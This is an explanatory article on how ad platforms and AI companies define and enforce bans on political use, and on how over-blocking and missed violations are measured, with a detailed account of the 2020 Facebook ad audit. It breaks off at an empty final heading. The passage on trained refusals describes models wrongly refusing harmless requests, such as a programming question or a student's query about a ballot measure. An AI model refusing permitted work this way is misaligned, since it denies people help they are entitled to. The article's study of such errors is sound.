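# Bans on political use: how ad platforms and AI companies define them, and the errors made in enforcing them

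## What a ban on political use is and how its errors are counted

A category ban prohibits a whole kind of content or use, whether or not a particular instance does harm. A rule against election ads is a category ban because it covers honest ads as well as dishonest ones, whereas a rule against giving voters the wrong polling date targets a specific harm. Ad platforms including Twitter, Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) have at various times refused to carry political ads in some or all countries. Some AI companies have banned political campaigning in their usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with their models.

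Facebook considered banning political ads in 2018 and decided against it. Harbath and Satterfield (2018) described the argument in *Hard Questions*, a series on the company's website. Some people saw a ban as the only sure protection against foreign interference, after Russian-backed ads had run on Facebook around the 2016 US presidential election. Others answered that a ban would favour incumbents and rich candidates, because newcomers rely on online ads, which usually cost less than television or print.

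A company that bans political use has to decide what counts as political and then find it among everything else that passes through its systems. It can make errors at either step.

### Four ways to define "political"

Companies and legislators have defined political use by who speaks, what the message says, how someone uses it, and whether it deceives. To compare these criteria, suppose a housing charity writes this post: "Our city needs homes that people can afford. Vote yes on Measure 7 on 3 November."

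Under a rule by speaker, whether an ad is political depends only on who sends it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), has applied since 10 October 2025 and relies partly on this criterion. It counts as political any advertising message by or for a "political actor", which includes parties, candidates, elected officeholders, members of governments and organisations that exist solely to influence a vote. Purely private or commercial messages are exempt, so a councillor's ad for her bakery doesn't count. Under this criterion, the charity's post is allowed because the charity is not a political actor. The same post would be banned if it came from a separate committee that the charity had founded just to win the vote on Measure 7.

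Whether a content rule applies depends on the words used. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers ads about any election, referendum or ballot initiative, and expressly includes "get out the vote" campaigns. It covers the charity's post, and would still cover it if the charity deleted "yes". Google's *Political content* policy covers fewer ballot measures. Its definition of a US election ad includes only state or territory measures that have qualified for the ballot, so it would not include an ad about a city's Measure 7.

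Definitions differ most on issue ads, which take up a contested public question without naming a candidate or party. *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads* (2021) compared the terms of four platforms and found that Facebook and TikTok treated ads about social issues as political, while Twitter and Google did not. Facebook had begun in 2018 with a list of 20 issues because its reviewers needed something definite to apply. Even with a list, nearly identical ads can be classified differently. Harbath and Satterfield explained that an immigration lawyer's ad was not political unless it also argued for immigration reform.

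The TTPA also has a content criterion, which covers messages "liable and designed to influence" a vote, voting behaviour or the making of laws. Whether a message meets it depends on the message's sponsor, wording, timing, objective and audience. The regulation exempts messages that merely promote turnout, but only when they come from official sources, so the exemption does not cover a charity's reminder to vote.

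A rule based on use restricts political messages according to their volume, their targeting and whether they are distributed automatically. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes this approach in its ban on political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the ban through "scaled campaign messaging", which means mass-produced or automatically distributed messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under this rule, the charity may get help with one post but may not generate 5,000 versions, each fitted to a different voter.

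Finally, a rule can prohibit deception but allow open political persuasion. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, forbids fake personas, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway opinion, and false information about voting procedures. The charity's signed post is allowed, but the same words would break the rule if the charity attributed them to an invented resident or hid that a property developer paid for them.

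Taking each criterion alone gives these verdicts:

| Version of the post | Rule by speaker | Rule by content | Rule by use | Rule by deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charity posts it once, under its own name | permits | prohibits | permits | permits |
| A political party posts it once, under its own name | prohibits | prohibits | permits | permits |
| The charity sends 5,000 personalised versions, openly labelled as AI-written | permits | prohibits | prohibits | permits |
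| The charity posts it once as an invented resident | permits | prohibits | permits | prohibits |

Actual rules mix the criteria, as the TTPA does with speaker and content. The effect of meeting a definition can also vary by place. Outside the EU, Meta generally requires advertisers whose ads meet its definition to prove their identity and label the ads. Inside the EU, it rejects those ads, except for voting information from election authorities. If Meta wrongly classes a business's ad as political, the consequences are therefore much worse inside the EU, where the business loses the ad, than outside it, where the business faces extra paperwork.

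The criteria also require different information. For many content rules, the text is enough or nearly enough. A speaker rule requires knowing reliably who the speaker is, and a use rule requires a count of messages and some knowledge of where they go. A deception rule requires facts that may not be in the text, such as whether the resident exists.

### Where a company can apply the ban

**Review of a finished ad.** The platform checks the finished ad before it runs. According to Meta's guide for advertisers, *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, the review may cover images, video, text, targeting information and the page the ad links to. Where Meta allows political ads, it also requires advertisers to prove who they are and where they live, and to name who paid for the ad. Reviewers can therefore see the complete message and know who sent it and who paid for it.

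Much of the enforcement depends on advertisers honestly declaring their political ads. An undeclared ad is a political ad that its advertiser did not mark as political, so the platform must recognise it by other signs. If Meta's automated systems or users flag such an ad after it starts running, and Meta finds that it lacks the required disclaimer, Meta takes it down and adds it to the ad library, its public archive of ads it has carried.

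A **trained refusal** occurs when a model declines a request, openly or by evasion, because of how it was trained. Developers can train a model on examples of requests it should turn down, and it generalises from them to new ones. The model has little information when it decides whether to refuse. It has the text of the conversation and any instructions from the business that deploys it, but it normally has no payment record and can't see other accounts. Anthropic acknowledges, in its document on how it wants Claude to behave, that the model "typically can't verify who it is speaking with". If a charity volunteer and a party's paid consultant type the same request, the model has the same evidence about both. A request for one slogan also doesn't show whether five people will read it or five million.

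A model can also generalise wrongly from examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program that a model may refuse because it is worded like a violent request. Similarly, a model trained to refuse requests for campaign propaganda could turn away a student who asks what a ballot measure would do.

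A **classifier** is a program that sorts items into categories, here permitted and prohibited. It runs alongside the main model and examines the request, the answer or both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. When one flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Many classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts, so it can tighten or loosen enforcement without retraining the main model. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time has the same blind spots as the model. Anthropic warns users that a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy.

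In usage monitoring, a provider later reviews an account's requests and activity to find breaches of its policy. This can reveal patterns that a single request would not show. For example, 3,000 requests overnight from linked accounts for friendly comments about a candidate may point to an influence operation, a coordinated and deceptive effort to sway public opinion or a political outcome. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks like a violation "only in aggregate". Reviewers can also look for signs such as unusual spikes in activity and compare them with outside reports. Penalties are heavier at this stage, up to closure of the account, but by the time a pattern has formed, the messages may already be in circulation.

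Outsiders can check these four points to very different degrees, and advertising is the most open to checking. Meta keeps every political and social issue ad that runs on Facebook and Instagram in a searchable library for seven years, where researchers can look for ads that Meta labelled wrongly. But an archive of ads that ran doesn't include the ads a platform rejected beforehand. A ban can also reduce the public record. Under Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025), the company stopped offering its report on political ads in the EU, though it kept older election ads public.

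Anyone with access to an AI model can test its refusals by sending it prompts and recording the answers. But the tester's prompts may look nothing like the requests the model gets from the public, and when a prompt is blocked, the tester often cannot tell whether the model or a classifier blocked it. Outsiders can see very little of account reviews. They rely on the cases that companies choose to publish and on complaints from people who lost access.

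### The two errors and how to measure them

Harbath and Satterfield wrote of Facebook's new system, "We know we'll miss some ads", and added that it would also pick out some it shouldn't. The first error is a missed violation, or false negative, in which the company lets through something the rule prohibits. The second is overblocking, or a false positive, in which the company blocks, refuses or penalises something the rule does not prohibit.

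Under both definitions, a decision is an error only if it misapplies the rule. If a platform bans everything about ballot measures and blocks the charity's post, it has made no error, even if the post is harmless. Any objection is then to how broad the rule is. Research on AI models often uses a different standard. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, defines false refusal as the mistaken rejection of harmless requests. By that definition, a model that declines to write the charity's post could commit a false refusal even while applying its maker's policy correctly.

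Three proportions describe how well enforcement works:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really break the rule.
- **Recall** is the share of all rule-breaking items that the company flags.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items, before any filtering, that break the rule.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests to an AI model, 10,000 (1%) are prohibited. A classifier catches 9,000 of these and misses 1,000, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 19,800 (2%) of the 990,000 permitted requests. Of the 28,800 requests it flags, 9,000 are violations, so its precision is 31%.

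The company could truthfully announce that its classifier sorts 98% of requests correctly, even though more than two in three of its flags would be against people who had broken no rule. A useless program that never flagged anything would sort 99% correctly.

If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it catches 900 of 1,000 prohibited requests and wrongly flags 2% of 999,000 permitted ones, or 19,980. Only 900 of the 20,880 flags are right, so precision drops to about 4%. This happens because violations have become rarer, while the number of permitted requests that the classifier can mistake for them has hardly changed.

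*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot r}{p \cdot r + (1-p) \cdot f}$$

At least half the flags are therefore right only if *r*/*f* is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier must flag prohibited requests at no less than 99 times the rate at which it flags permitted ones. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates the same figure for tools that predict rare violence. At a base rate of 0.1%, the required ratio is 999. The ratio for the classifier in the example is 45 (90% divided by 2%).

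One remedy is a stricter threshold, meaning that the classifier needs a higher score before it flags a request. Suppose that under the stricter setting it wrongly flags only 0.2% of permitted requests but catches only 60% of the prohibited ones. For each million requests the results are:

| Base rate | Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
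| 1% | original | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1% | stricter | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 75% |
| 0.1% | original | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | stricter | 600 | 400 | 1,998 | 23% |

At the 1% base rate, the stricter threshold wrongly flags 17,820 fewer permitted requests but misses 3,000 more violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the violations are and what happens after a flag. A company may accept many false alarms if a flag only sends the request to a human reviewer, but 31% precision is very poor if a flag closes an account.

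The base rate also depends on the rule. If a company widens its ban from deceptive political messages to all political messages but keeps the same classifier and threshold, many flags that used to be mistakes now count as correct. Measured precision rises even though the classifier blocks the same messages as before. A precision figure therefore means little without the wording of the rule.

Measuring precision is fairly easy, because a company can recheck a sample of what it flagged. Measuring recall is harder because it takes a random sample of everything, flagged or not, as *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) notes. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random requests to find 100 violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) proposes reducing this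 work by sampling risky and widely viewed items more often, then adjusting the estimate to correct for the uneven sampling. But that requires access to the full stream of content, which outsiders rarely have. Ad archives gave outsiders unusual access, which Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) used in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* to count both kinds of error in Facebook's political-ad detection in 2020 and 2021.

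Even without a random sample, known misses set an upper limit on recall. If a platform has correctly removed 10,000 political ads and someone then confirms 530 that it missed, recall is at most about 95%, and each further confirmed miss lowers the limit. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) develops this method for platforms' own records and cautions that a later removal does not by itself prove the original decision was wrong.

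## Early advertising bans: Twitter from 2019 and the pauses around the 2020 US election

Twitter banned political ads in France before it banned them worldwide. A French law that took effect in December 2018 required platforms to disclose who had paid for political ads in the run-up to an election, and how much. According to the French government's information service, Twitter did not know how to comply and so blocked all political campaigns. In spring 2019 the service tried to buy promoted tweets for #OuiJeVote ("Yes, I vote"), which urged people to register for the European elections in May, and Twitter refused. *Twitter blocks French government with its own fake news law* (BBC) notes that Twitter's guidelines at the time allowed neither campaign ads nor issue ads in France. *Twitter blocks French government ad campaign using France's own fake news law* (Beswick, 2019) reports officials'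 objection that the tweets were public information and did not come from a party.

Twitter lifted the block and authorised the ads on 4 April 2019, after its executives had met French officials, according to Inquirer Technology's *Twitter stops blocking French government's ad campaign* (2019). The law required only disclosure, and the government pointed out that other platforms had managed to provide it. Twitter had banned the whole category of ads because that was easier than meeting the disclosure requirement. Meta and Google later made the same choice across the EU.

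### Twitter's global ban

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced a worldwide ban on political ads on 30 October 2019, and it took effect on 22 November. In his statement, reproduced in AdExchanger's *Twitter To Ban Political Advertising*, he argued that a political message earns its reach when people decide to follow an account or retweet it, and that payment takes that decision away from them. He had considered banning only candidates' ads, but rejected the idea because issue ads would offer a way round the rule and because it seemed unfair to let everyone except candidates pay to push an issue. The ban exempted ads supporting voter registration from the start.

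The final rule restricted ads by both their content and who was buying them. Under the wording quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *Twitter Releases New Global Political Advertising Policy* (2019), an ad was political if it referred to a candidate, a party, an elected or appointed official, an election, a referendum, a ballot measure, legislation, a regulation, a directive or a court outcome, even if it took no side. Candidates, parties and officials could not buy ads on any subject. In the US, the same applied to political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, and to 501(c)(4) organisations, nonprofits that can lobby and do some electoral work.

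News publishers with a large readership could run ads that mentioned political content as long as the ads did not argue for or against it. X's *Political content FAQs* (Twitter became X in 2023) sets the minimum at 100,000 monthly visitors for ads in one country and 3 million for ads worldwide.

A separate policy covered "cause-based" ads, which educate, raise awareness or call for action on civic engagement, economic growth, the environment or social equity. X's *Cause-based advertising policy* requires these advertisers to get certified first and limits their targeting. They may target by keyword, interest and location, but the location can be no smaller than a state, province or region. They may not upload their own lists of people to reach, or target terms such as "conservative" or "liberal". A company's ad must also fit values the company has publicly stated, and its primary goal must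 not be to drive a political, judicial, legislative or regulatory outcome.

Whether an ad counted as cause-based or political therefore depended mostly on what it named. X's *Cause-based advertising FAQs* allows calls to action unless they refer to political content or a barred advertiser. The housing charity's post about Measure 7 would have broken the rule because it named a ballot measure. With only its first sentence, "Our city needs homes that people can afford", it could have run as a cause ad, but the charity would have had to show it to the whole state to reach one city. When the advertiser was a company, reviewers also had to judge the ad's purpose. Del Harvey, Twitter's head of trust and safety, conceded that "some areas will be more subjective", according to AdExchanger's *Twitter unveils its political ad ban policy with scant details on enforcement*.

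### Climate groups and oil companies

The sharpest objections concerned climate change. Twitter already labelled some ads as issue ads, but the journalist Emily Atkin found more than a dozen ExxonMobil tweets on climate without that label. If Twitter banned only the ads it currently labelled, ExxonMobil could keep advertising while its critics were blocked. Common Dreams' *While New Twitter Policy Will Ban Green Groups' Climate Ads* (2019) relayed her findings, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, made the same complaint. Dorsey replied to Warren that he was "taking all this into consideration", according to Campaign Asia.

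In *EDF Urges Twitter to Create Level Playing Field on Issues*, Pooley, the Environmental Defense Fund's communications chief, told Twitter that it had labelled all of the fund's ads as issue ads and none of ExxonMobil's. He suggested banning only ads by or about candidates and parties, which would spare Twitter the "impossible task" of working out which corporate ads were meant to influence policy.

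The cause policy, published ten days after Warren's tweet, partly addressed this by letting environmental charities advertise if they named no law or politician, but it did not help 501(c)(4) groups. Mooney's *Twitter to Hit Muffle on Advocacy Ads and 501(c)(4)s*, written for the liberal Alliance for Justice, compared two advertisers. ExxonMobil had paid for 271,000 views of a video telling people not to be misled by news reports about what it had known of climate change. That video would probably remain acceptable, since it attacked the press and not a law. The Environmental Defense Action Fund had promoted a newspaper article on climate change in South Florida, and as a 501(c)(4) it could no longer buy any ads. Mooney added that the policy affected conservative groups such as Americans for Tax Reform in the same way.

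Pooley's narrower rule would have been much easier to apply, but Dorsey reasonably worried that it would let a campaign's allies buy ads on the campaign's favourite issue without mentioning the candidate. A wider ban prevents this but makes the company decide what counts as an issue.

### What the ban blocked and missed

ProMarket (2020), a small economics publication, described two rejections. In December 2019 Twitter refused its ad for a podcast episode on health-care reform. In October 2020 Twitter stopped another of its ads after a couple of hours. That ad promoted an article by the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Wolf and consisted of his name and the headline, which mentioned Donald Trump. ProMarket did not meet the readership requirement for news publishers, but the *Financial Times* could probably have advertised the same article. The Wolf rejection was not strictly an enforcement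 error, because the rule covered any mention of an elected official, even in an ad that was clearly not campaigning.

Certification was another obstacle. Cohen's *The Twitter Challenge That Isn't Being Discussed?* recounts how Twitter halted his communications firm's promoted tweet about a blog post on climate messaging because the firm lacked certification. The firm applied but had heard nothing nearly two months later, so for it the restriction amounted to a ban. In 2023, after the company had started relaxing its rules, X wrongly blocked the Freedom Forum, a nonpartisan free-speech nonprofit, from advertising a family event with no political content. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk's X blocked a First Amendment nonprofit from running ads* (2023) reports that X blamed a system error and reversed the block only after a journalist asked about it.

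On the other side, Atkin (2021) concluded in *Twitter's Big Oil ad loophole* that Twitter had been letting the oil industry break the ban while President Biden was issuing orders against fossil fuels. A year earlier, Atkin (2020) reported in *Twitter says Big Oil's pandemic ads aren't "political"* that Twitter had judged the industry's ads during the pandemic not to be political, even though the industry was lobbying for a bailout. These cases came to light because someone complained or went looking, so they are weak evidence of how common either error was.

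On 3 January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it was relaxing its rules on cause-based ads in the US and would allow more political advertising in the coming weeks. Its stated reason was that cause ads can "facilitate public conversation around important topics". The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Elon Musk plans to open Twitter's gates to all kinds of political* (2023), saw the change as part of Musk's effort to raise revenue. Cause ads aimed only at the US are now exempt from the cause policy's restrictions.

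X has partly lifted the ban. By July 2026, its *Political Content* policy allowed ads that mention politics in 17 countries and campaign ads in 14, none of them in the EU. The policy still uses the 2019 definition of political content, and advertisers in the remaining countries may not mention anything it covers.

### Facebook and Google around the 2020 election

Facebook had declined to ban political ads in 2018, and in 2020 it tried temporary bans instead. It and Google stopped ads in the US during these periods:

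| Company | Period | Ads stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 27 October to 3 November 2020 | New political and issue ads; ads already shown at least once could continue |
| Facebook | Close of polls on 3 November 2020 to 4 March 2021 | All political and issue ads, except ads on the Georgia runoffs from 16 December to 5 January |
| Google | Close of polls on 3 November to 10 December 2020 | Election-related ads |
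| Google | 14 January to 24 February 2021 | Election-related ads, and ads on the impeachment, the inauguration or protests in Washington |

Facebook's first measure was meant to help the public scrutinise ads in the final week before the election, since every ad would already be in the ad library (Bolden, 2020, *Facebook's Election Advertising Restrictions*). The second was meant to "reduce opportunities for confusion or abuse" while votes were being counted. Google based its election pause on its "sensitive event" policy, which it also uses for public health crises, and applied the policy again after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That second pause made no exception for news organisations or merchandise sellers, according to NDTV. Google's election pause affected more than 5 million ads, according to a company figure cited by The Washington Times (2021).

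The final-week block immediately stopped some ads that should have been allowed. An ad could keep running only if Facebook's systems detected that the ad library had recorded it before the deadline. Because of flaws in that check, some ads that met the rule were "paused improperly", Facebook admitted in a statement quoted in Research Live's *'Technical issues' affect Facebook political ads*. Facebook said that the problem involved a small proportion of ads and affected both parties, and that some advertisers had misunderstood its instructions. It also insisted that no person had paused an ad and that there was no partisan motive, according to Axios' *Technical glitch in Facebook's ad tools creates political firestorm* (2020).

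Joe Biden's campaign said the block had caught thousands of its approved ads. It estimated its lost fundraising at $500,000, according to WISH-TV's *Biden campaign blames Facebook for $500K in lost fundraising*. A consultant at a large Democratic agency later estimated that as many as 70% of the agency's ads had had problems. Neither side provided data that outsiders could use to check its figures.

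Two of Facebook's rules also conflicted. An ad for the final week had to run before 27 October, but before that date the statement "Election Day is today" was false, and Facebook prohibited false statements about voting. Facebook told the Biden campaign that it could not launch ads with that message. NDTV (2020) reported that one of the campaign's advisers then posted a screenshot of a Trump ad that used it.

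Bolden tried to check compliance from outside but could not do so with the ad library. The archive included ads with start dates after 27 October. These may have been legitimate, because changing an old ad's budget or audience gave it a new start date, but she could not tell from the library. After 4 November she found no active ads classed as political. Her search would have missed any undeclared ads that Facebook had also failed to recognise as political. Counting those required the audit by Le Pochat and colleagues.

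### Who lost reach

Much of the harm came from blocking ads that did fall under Facebook's own definition. In March 2021, Facebook said that the pause had to include issue ads to be effective, and that its systems did not distinguish them from electoral ads (Axios, *Facebook to lift political ad ban imposed after November election*, 2021). The pause therefore stopped public-health ads asking people to wear masks during a winter wave of Covid-19 (NPR, 2020). It also blocked charities' ads in November and December, when they raise a significant part of their yearly income. *Now what?*, by M+R, an agency that works for nonprofits, listed food banks, wildlife protection and emergency relief for children among the causes affected.

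Election offices lost their Facebook ads in the last week before the vote, when people most need to know where and how to cast a ballot. Facebook refused to exempt the offices and pointed them to a free alert tool. ProPublica's *Facebook's Political Ad Ban Also Threatens Ability to Spread Accurate Information* found that many could not use the tool because it required a page without the officeholder's name or photograph.

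The pauses also affected Georgia, where two runoffs on 5 January 2021 would decide control of the Senate. Roll Call's *Social media ad ban hampers Georgia Senate runoff efforts* (2020) reported that strategists from both parties said the pauses cut candidates off from donors and supporters just as the races drew national attention. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported that most of the money went to local broadcast ads instead. Google resumed political ads on 10 December. Six days later Facebook began allowing ads about the runoffs aimed at Georgia voters, giving priority to campaigns, parties and election officials. Schiff (2020), in *An Update on the Georgia Runoff Elections*, wrote that advertisers "across the political spectrum" had asked for this. Facebook ended the exception on the day of the vote.

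### Did the bans work, and for whom?

The most detailed evidence comes from a Duke University policy brief by Babwah Brennen and Perault (2021). They interviewed 22 people, mostly campaign professionals. Thirteen of the interviewees were Democrats and six were Republicans. The brief also uses federal spending records, the platforms' ad archives and a database of fact-checks.

Babwah Brennen and Perault found little evidence that the bans had reduced misinformation. Facebook's final-week block depended on people using the time to check ads, and hardly anyone did. A search of a fact-check database for the last month of the campaign found nine fact-checks that mentioned ads, none about an ad on Facebook. This weakens Facebook's explanation of how the block would help, but the brief did not examine whether the ads became more truthful, so the block could still have helped in some other way. False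 claims continued in ordinary posts, and candidates with few followers could no longer buy ads to answer them. Some money moved to automated ad exchanges, which kept no public archive that Babwah Brennen and Perault knew of.

In the records studied, payments for Facebook ads fell by 15% between the first and second halves of the last month before the 2020 election. Over the same weeks, they had risen by 105% in 2016 and 325% in 2018. The records leave out much of what agencies spent on campaigns' behalf, and agency spending may be as much as 93% of all advertising spending. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

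Rich campaigns coped better. They prepared spare ads before the deadline and hired consultants, and in Georgia they could afford to try streaming services and paid influencers. The brief's example of a campaign with the most to lose is Wally White's. White, a Democrat running for the North Carolina Senate, raised $19,287 against $2,094,345 for Phil Berger, the chamber's leader, and had 220 Facebook followers to Berger's nearly 130,000. His case shows the risk rather than an actual loss, because a nonprofit warned him of the cut-off and he got his ads up in time. Babwah Brennen and Perault also thought the bans had probably hurt Democrats more, because Democrats relied more on Facebook to raise small donations and turn out voters, but they expected the overall effect on results to be small.

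Facebook had already heard the objection in 2018 that a ban on political ads protects incumbents. Dorsey anticipated it and replied that many social movements had grown very large without political ads. The journalist Ryan Grim answered that unknown candidates use ads to find their first supporters and collect contact details, which they need before they can organise anyone. Dorsey's reply applies better to a movement with years to grow than to a challenger with ten weeks. A ban on paid reach also doesn't affect the free reach of people who already have a following, as officeholders usually do.

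Supporters of bans have a precedent in television. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that many European democracies have long prohibited paid political ads on TV during elections, to keep wealthy interests from distorting the vote and to give parties an equal chance. It identifies a similar danger online, because finely targeted campaigns may favour parties that can afford the data and expertise. But the equalising effect of a ban depends on what the medium costs, and banning a cheaper medium leaves poorer candidates with fewer ways to advertise. The Duke brief cites research on US state legislative races in which fewer than 10% of candidates advertised on television and close to 40% advertised on Facebook.

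Simplicity is a stronger argument for a ban than equality. A company that refuses all political ads does not have to decide whether a politician is lying, and it can tell every party that the same rule applies. But Twitter ended up with a list of barred advertisers, a readership test and a certification scheme, and it had to judge oil companies' motives for advertising.

Babwah Brennen and Perault recommended that platforms accept political ads in the 2022 midterms and announce any policy change at least six months before election day. They wanted companies to assess the likely effects of a ban beforehand, publish a review 6 to 12 months after it took effect, and hold paid content to at least the same standards as ordinary posts. They also thought Congress should criminalize deception intended to stop people from voting.

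Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, repeated the final-week block in 2022 and again included election offices, according to Votebeat. Meta's 2024 block was due to end with the election, but on 4 November, the day before the vote, its *Upcoming 2024 restriction period for US ads* (2024) said the block would continue until later in the week.

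## Facebook's political-ad detection, audited in 2020 and 2021

When Bolden searched Facebook's ad library after the 2020 election, she could not see political ads that ran without the label. Le Pochat and colleagues had been collecting the data needed to count them. Their audit covers 33.8 million ads that 215,030 advertisers ran between July 2020 and February 2021.

The audited rule was mostly a disclosure rule, not a ban. Advertisers who had passed Facebook's identity checks could run political ads as long as they declared them. Facebook enforced the rule in about 120 countries, and in roughly half of them it covered social issues as well as elections and politics. The only ban in the audit was the pause on political ads around the US election.

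### How the researchers found the errors

Facebook offered two ways to search its ad library. An automated interface returned only ads that Facebook had classed as political, so it left out any political ads that Facebook had missed. The public website showed every ad a page was currently running, but ads not classed as political disappeared once they ended. Le Pochat and colleagues wrote software that visited the website about once a day and saved the active ads. Fourteen days after first saving an ad, the software checked whether Facebook had since marked it as political.

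To find false positives, the researchers drew a random sample of 300 US ads that Facebook had flagged as political after launch, and for comparison 300 that advertisers had declared political themselves. Three of the researchers labelled all 600, using Facebook's definition of political rather than their own. They then met to correct simple mistakes, such as an overlooked reference to a politician. If they still found the definition too ambiguous to settle a case, they recorded a disagreement.

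To count missed violations, the researchers listed 102,617 pages that clearly belonged to political actors, using election registers, curated lists and the category each page had chosen, such as "Politician" or "Political Party". Under Facebook's policy, every ad from such a page is political, whatever its subject. The researchers counted an ad as missed if it ran without a declaration and Facebook did not flag it within 14 days.

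The data have three main gaps:

- The researchers followed only pages with at least one known political ad, so an advertiser that had never declared an ad or had one flagged was outside the audit.
- The website failed to load all the ads of very large advertisers. A check against the automated interface showed that the researchers lacked about a quarter of the political ads.
- Ads that Facebook stopped before launch never enter the library. Facebook said that before the 2020 election it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US from advertisers who had not completed its authorisation process. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those rejections were correct, or how many were repeat attempts with the same ad.

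### Precision, recall and the ads they cover

Advertisers declared about 4.1 million of the ads. Facebook flagged another 72,678 within 14 days of launch, and the researchers found 116,963 that it had missed.

Of the 300 flagged US ads in the sample, 166 (55%) fell outside Facebook's definition and 65 (22%) fell within it. The authors could not agree on the remaining 69 (23%). Applying the 55% to all flagged ads worldwide gives 40,191 wrong detections and leaves 32,487 correct ones. From these figures,

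$$\text{precision} = \frac{32{,}487}{32{,}487 + 40{,}191} \approx 0.45 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{32{,}487}{32{,}487 + 116{,}963} \approx 0.22$$

The precision figure counts every disputed ad as a correct detection. If they were all wrong detections, precision would be 22% and recall 12%. The calculation also assumes that Facebook's flags were as accurate elsewhere as in the US.

The recall figure counts correct detections on all kinds of pages, but counts misses only on clearly political ones. If an environmental charity ran an undeclared issue ad and Facebook overlooked it, the audit did not count the miss. On clearly political pages alone, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, a recall of 4.9%. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites a similar estimate for the EU, where Meta's systems missed 92.3% of undeclared political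 ads. All these figures describe detection after launch. Including the ads that Facebook correctly stopped before launch would raise recall by an unknown amount.

The audit's best-known percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | Ads counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of detections were wrong | 166 ads outside Facebook's definition | 300 US ads that Facebook flagged after launch |
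| 61% more ads missed than detected | 116,963 misses from clearly political pages worldwide | 72,678 detections, right or wrong, from all pages worldwide |
| 83% of decisions were wrong | 157,154 misses and wrong detections | 189,641 ads without a declaration that Facebook or the researchers classed as political |
| 4.5% of ads missed | 116,963 misses from clearly political pages | All 2.6 million ads from those pages, including declared ones |

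The 83% figure comes from *Summary of findings* by Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University group that took part in the audit. The figure excludes more than 29 million non-political ads that Facebook correctly left alone. If those are included, Facebook correctly judged 99.5% of the ads that ran without a declaration.

Both percentages are calculated correctly. They differ because political ads were rare among the ads without a declaration, making up about 0.5% by the audit's count. Facebook wrongly flagged about 0.14% of the non-political ones, or one in 700.

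These rates have little bearing on the 4.1 million ads that advertisers declared as political, which Facebook did not have to detect. In the sample of 300 declared ads, the researchers judged 275 to be political and 10 not to be, with 15 disputed. If every declared ad is counted as political, about 97% of the known political ads were either declared or correctly flagged, and 99% of those were declared by advertisers.

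### Typical errors and their causes

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes three ads that Facebook had flagged as political. One, from the Las Vegas car dealer Friendly Ford, invited people to "check out our new models and competitive pricing". Another, from a news app, reported 11 new cases of Covid-19 in Madison County, and the third, from a different app, advertised a peanut butter pie recipe.

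Some of the missed ads in the collection look just as harmless. Elizabeth Warren's page advertised a sale of campaign merchandise, and a German member of parliament invited people to go running with him and talk about politics. These count as political mainly because of who ran them. Others are clearly political. Vlaams Belang, a Belgian party, asked users to like an ad if they didn't want a mosque in their municipality, and a US congressional candidate asked for donations.

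The two kinds of error suggest that Facebook relied too much on an ad's content and too little on its sender. Le Pochat and colleagues noted that its systems apparently did not use obvious signals, such as a page describing itself as a political party. If Facebook had automatically treated every ad from the clearly political pages as political, it would have caught all 116,963 ads it missed.

Laura Edelson, who co-wrote the audit, offered a possible explanation for the false positives in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). She said Facebook seemed to use a "rudimentary" keyword model in the US. Facebook was flagging ads that mentioned vaccines or showed someone in a mask, she said, and had to create an exemption for government health bodies.

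The audit gives this explanation only limited support. It attributed six of the 166 wrong detections to a likely keyword match, such as a shop called "Mayors". It attributed most of the errors to ambiguity in the policy, which covers social issue ads that "seek to influence public opinion". That could explain why Facebook flagged ads about health and Covid-19, which made up 42 of the wrong detections. But the largest group, with 73, was ads for commercial products and services, and the audit often could not establish why Facebook had flagged those, because outsiders cannot see which signal caused an error.

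Facebook usually acted quickly on the ads it detected, half of which ran for less than two days. Users still saw the detected ads more than 2 billion times before Facebook removed them. Facebook apparently caught another 49,263 ads only after they had finished running, when it could add them to the archive but could no longer stop anyone from seeing them.

### Differences between countries

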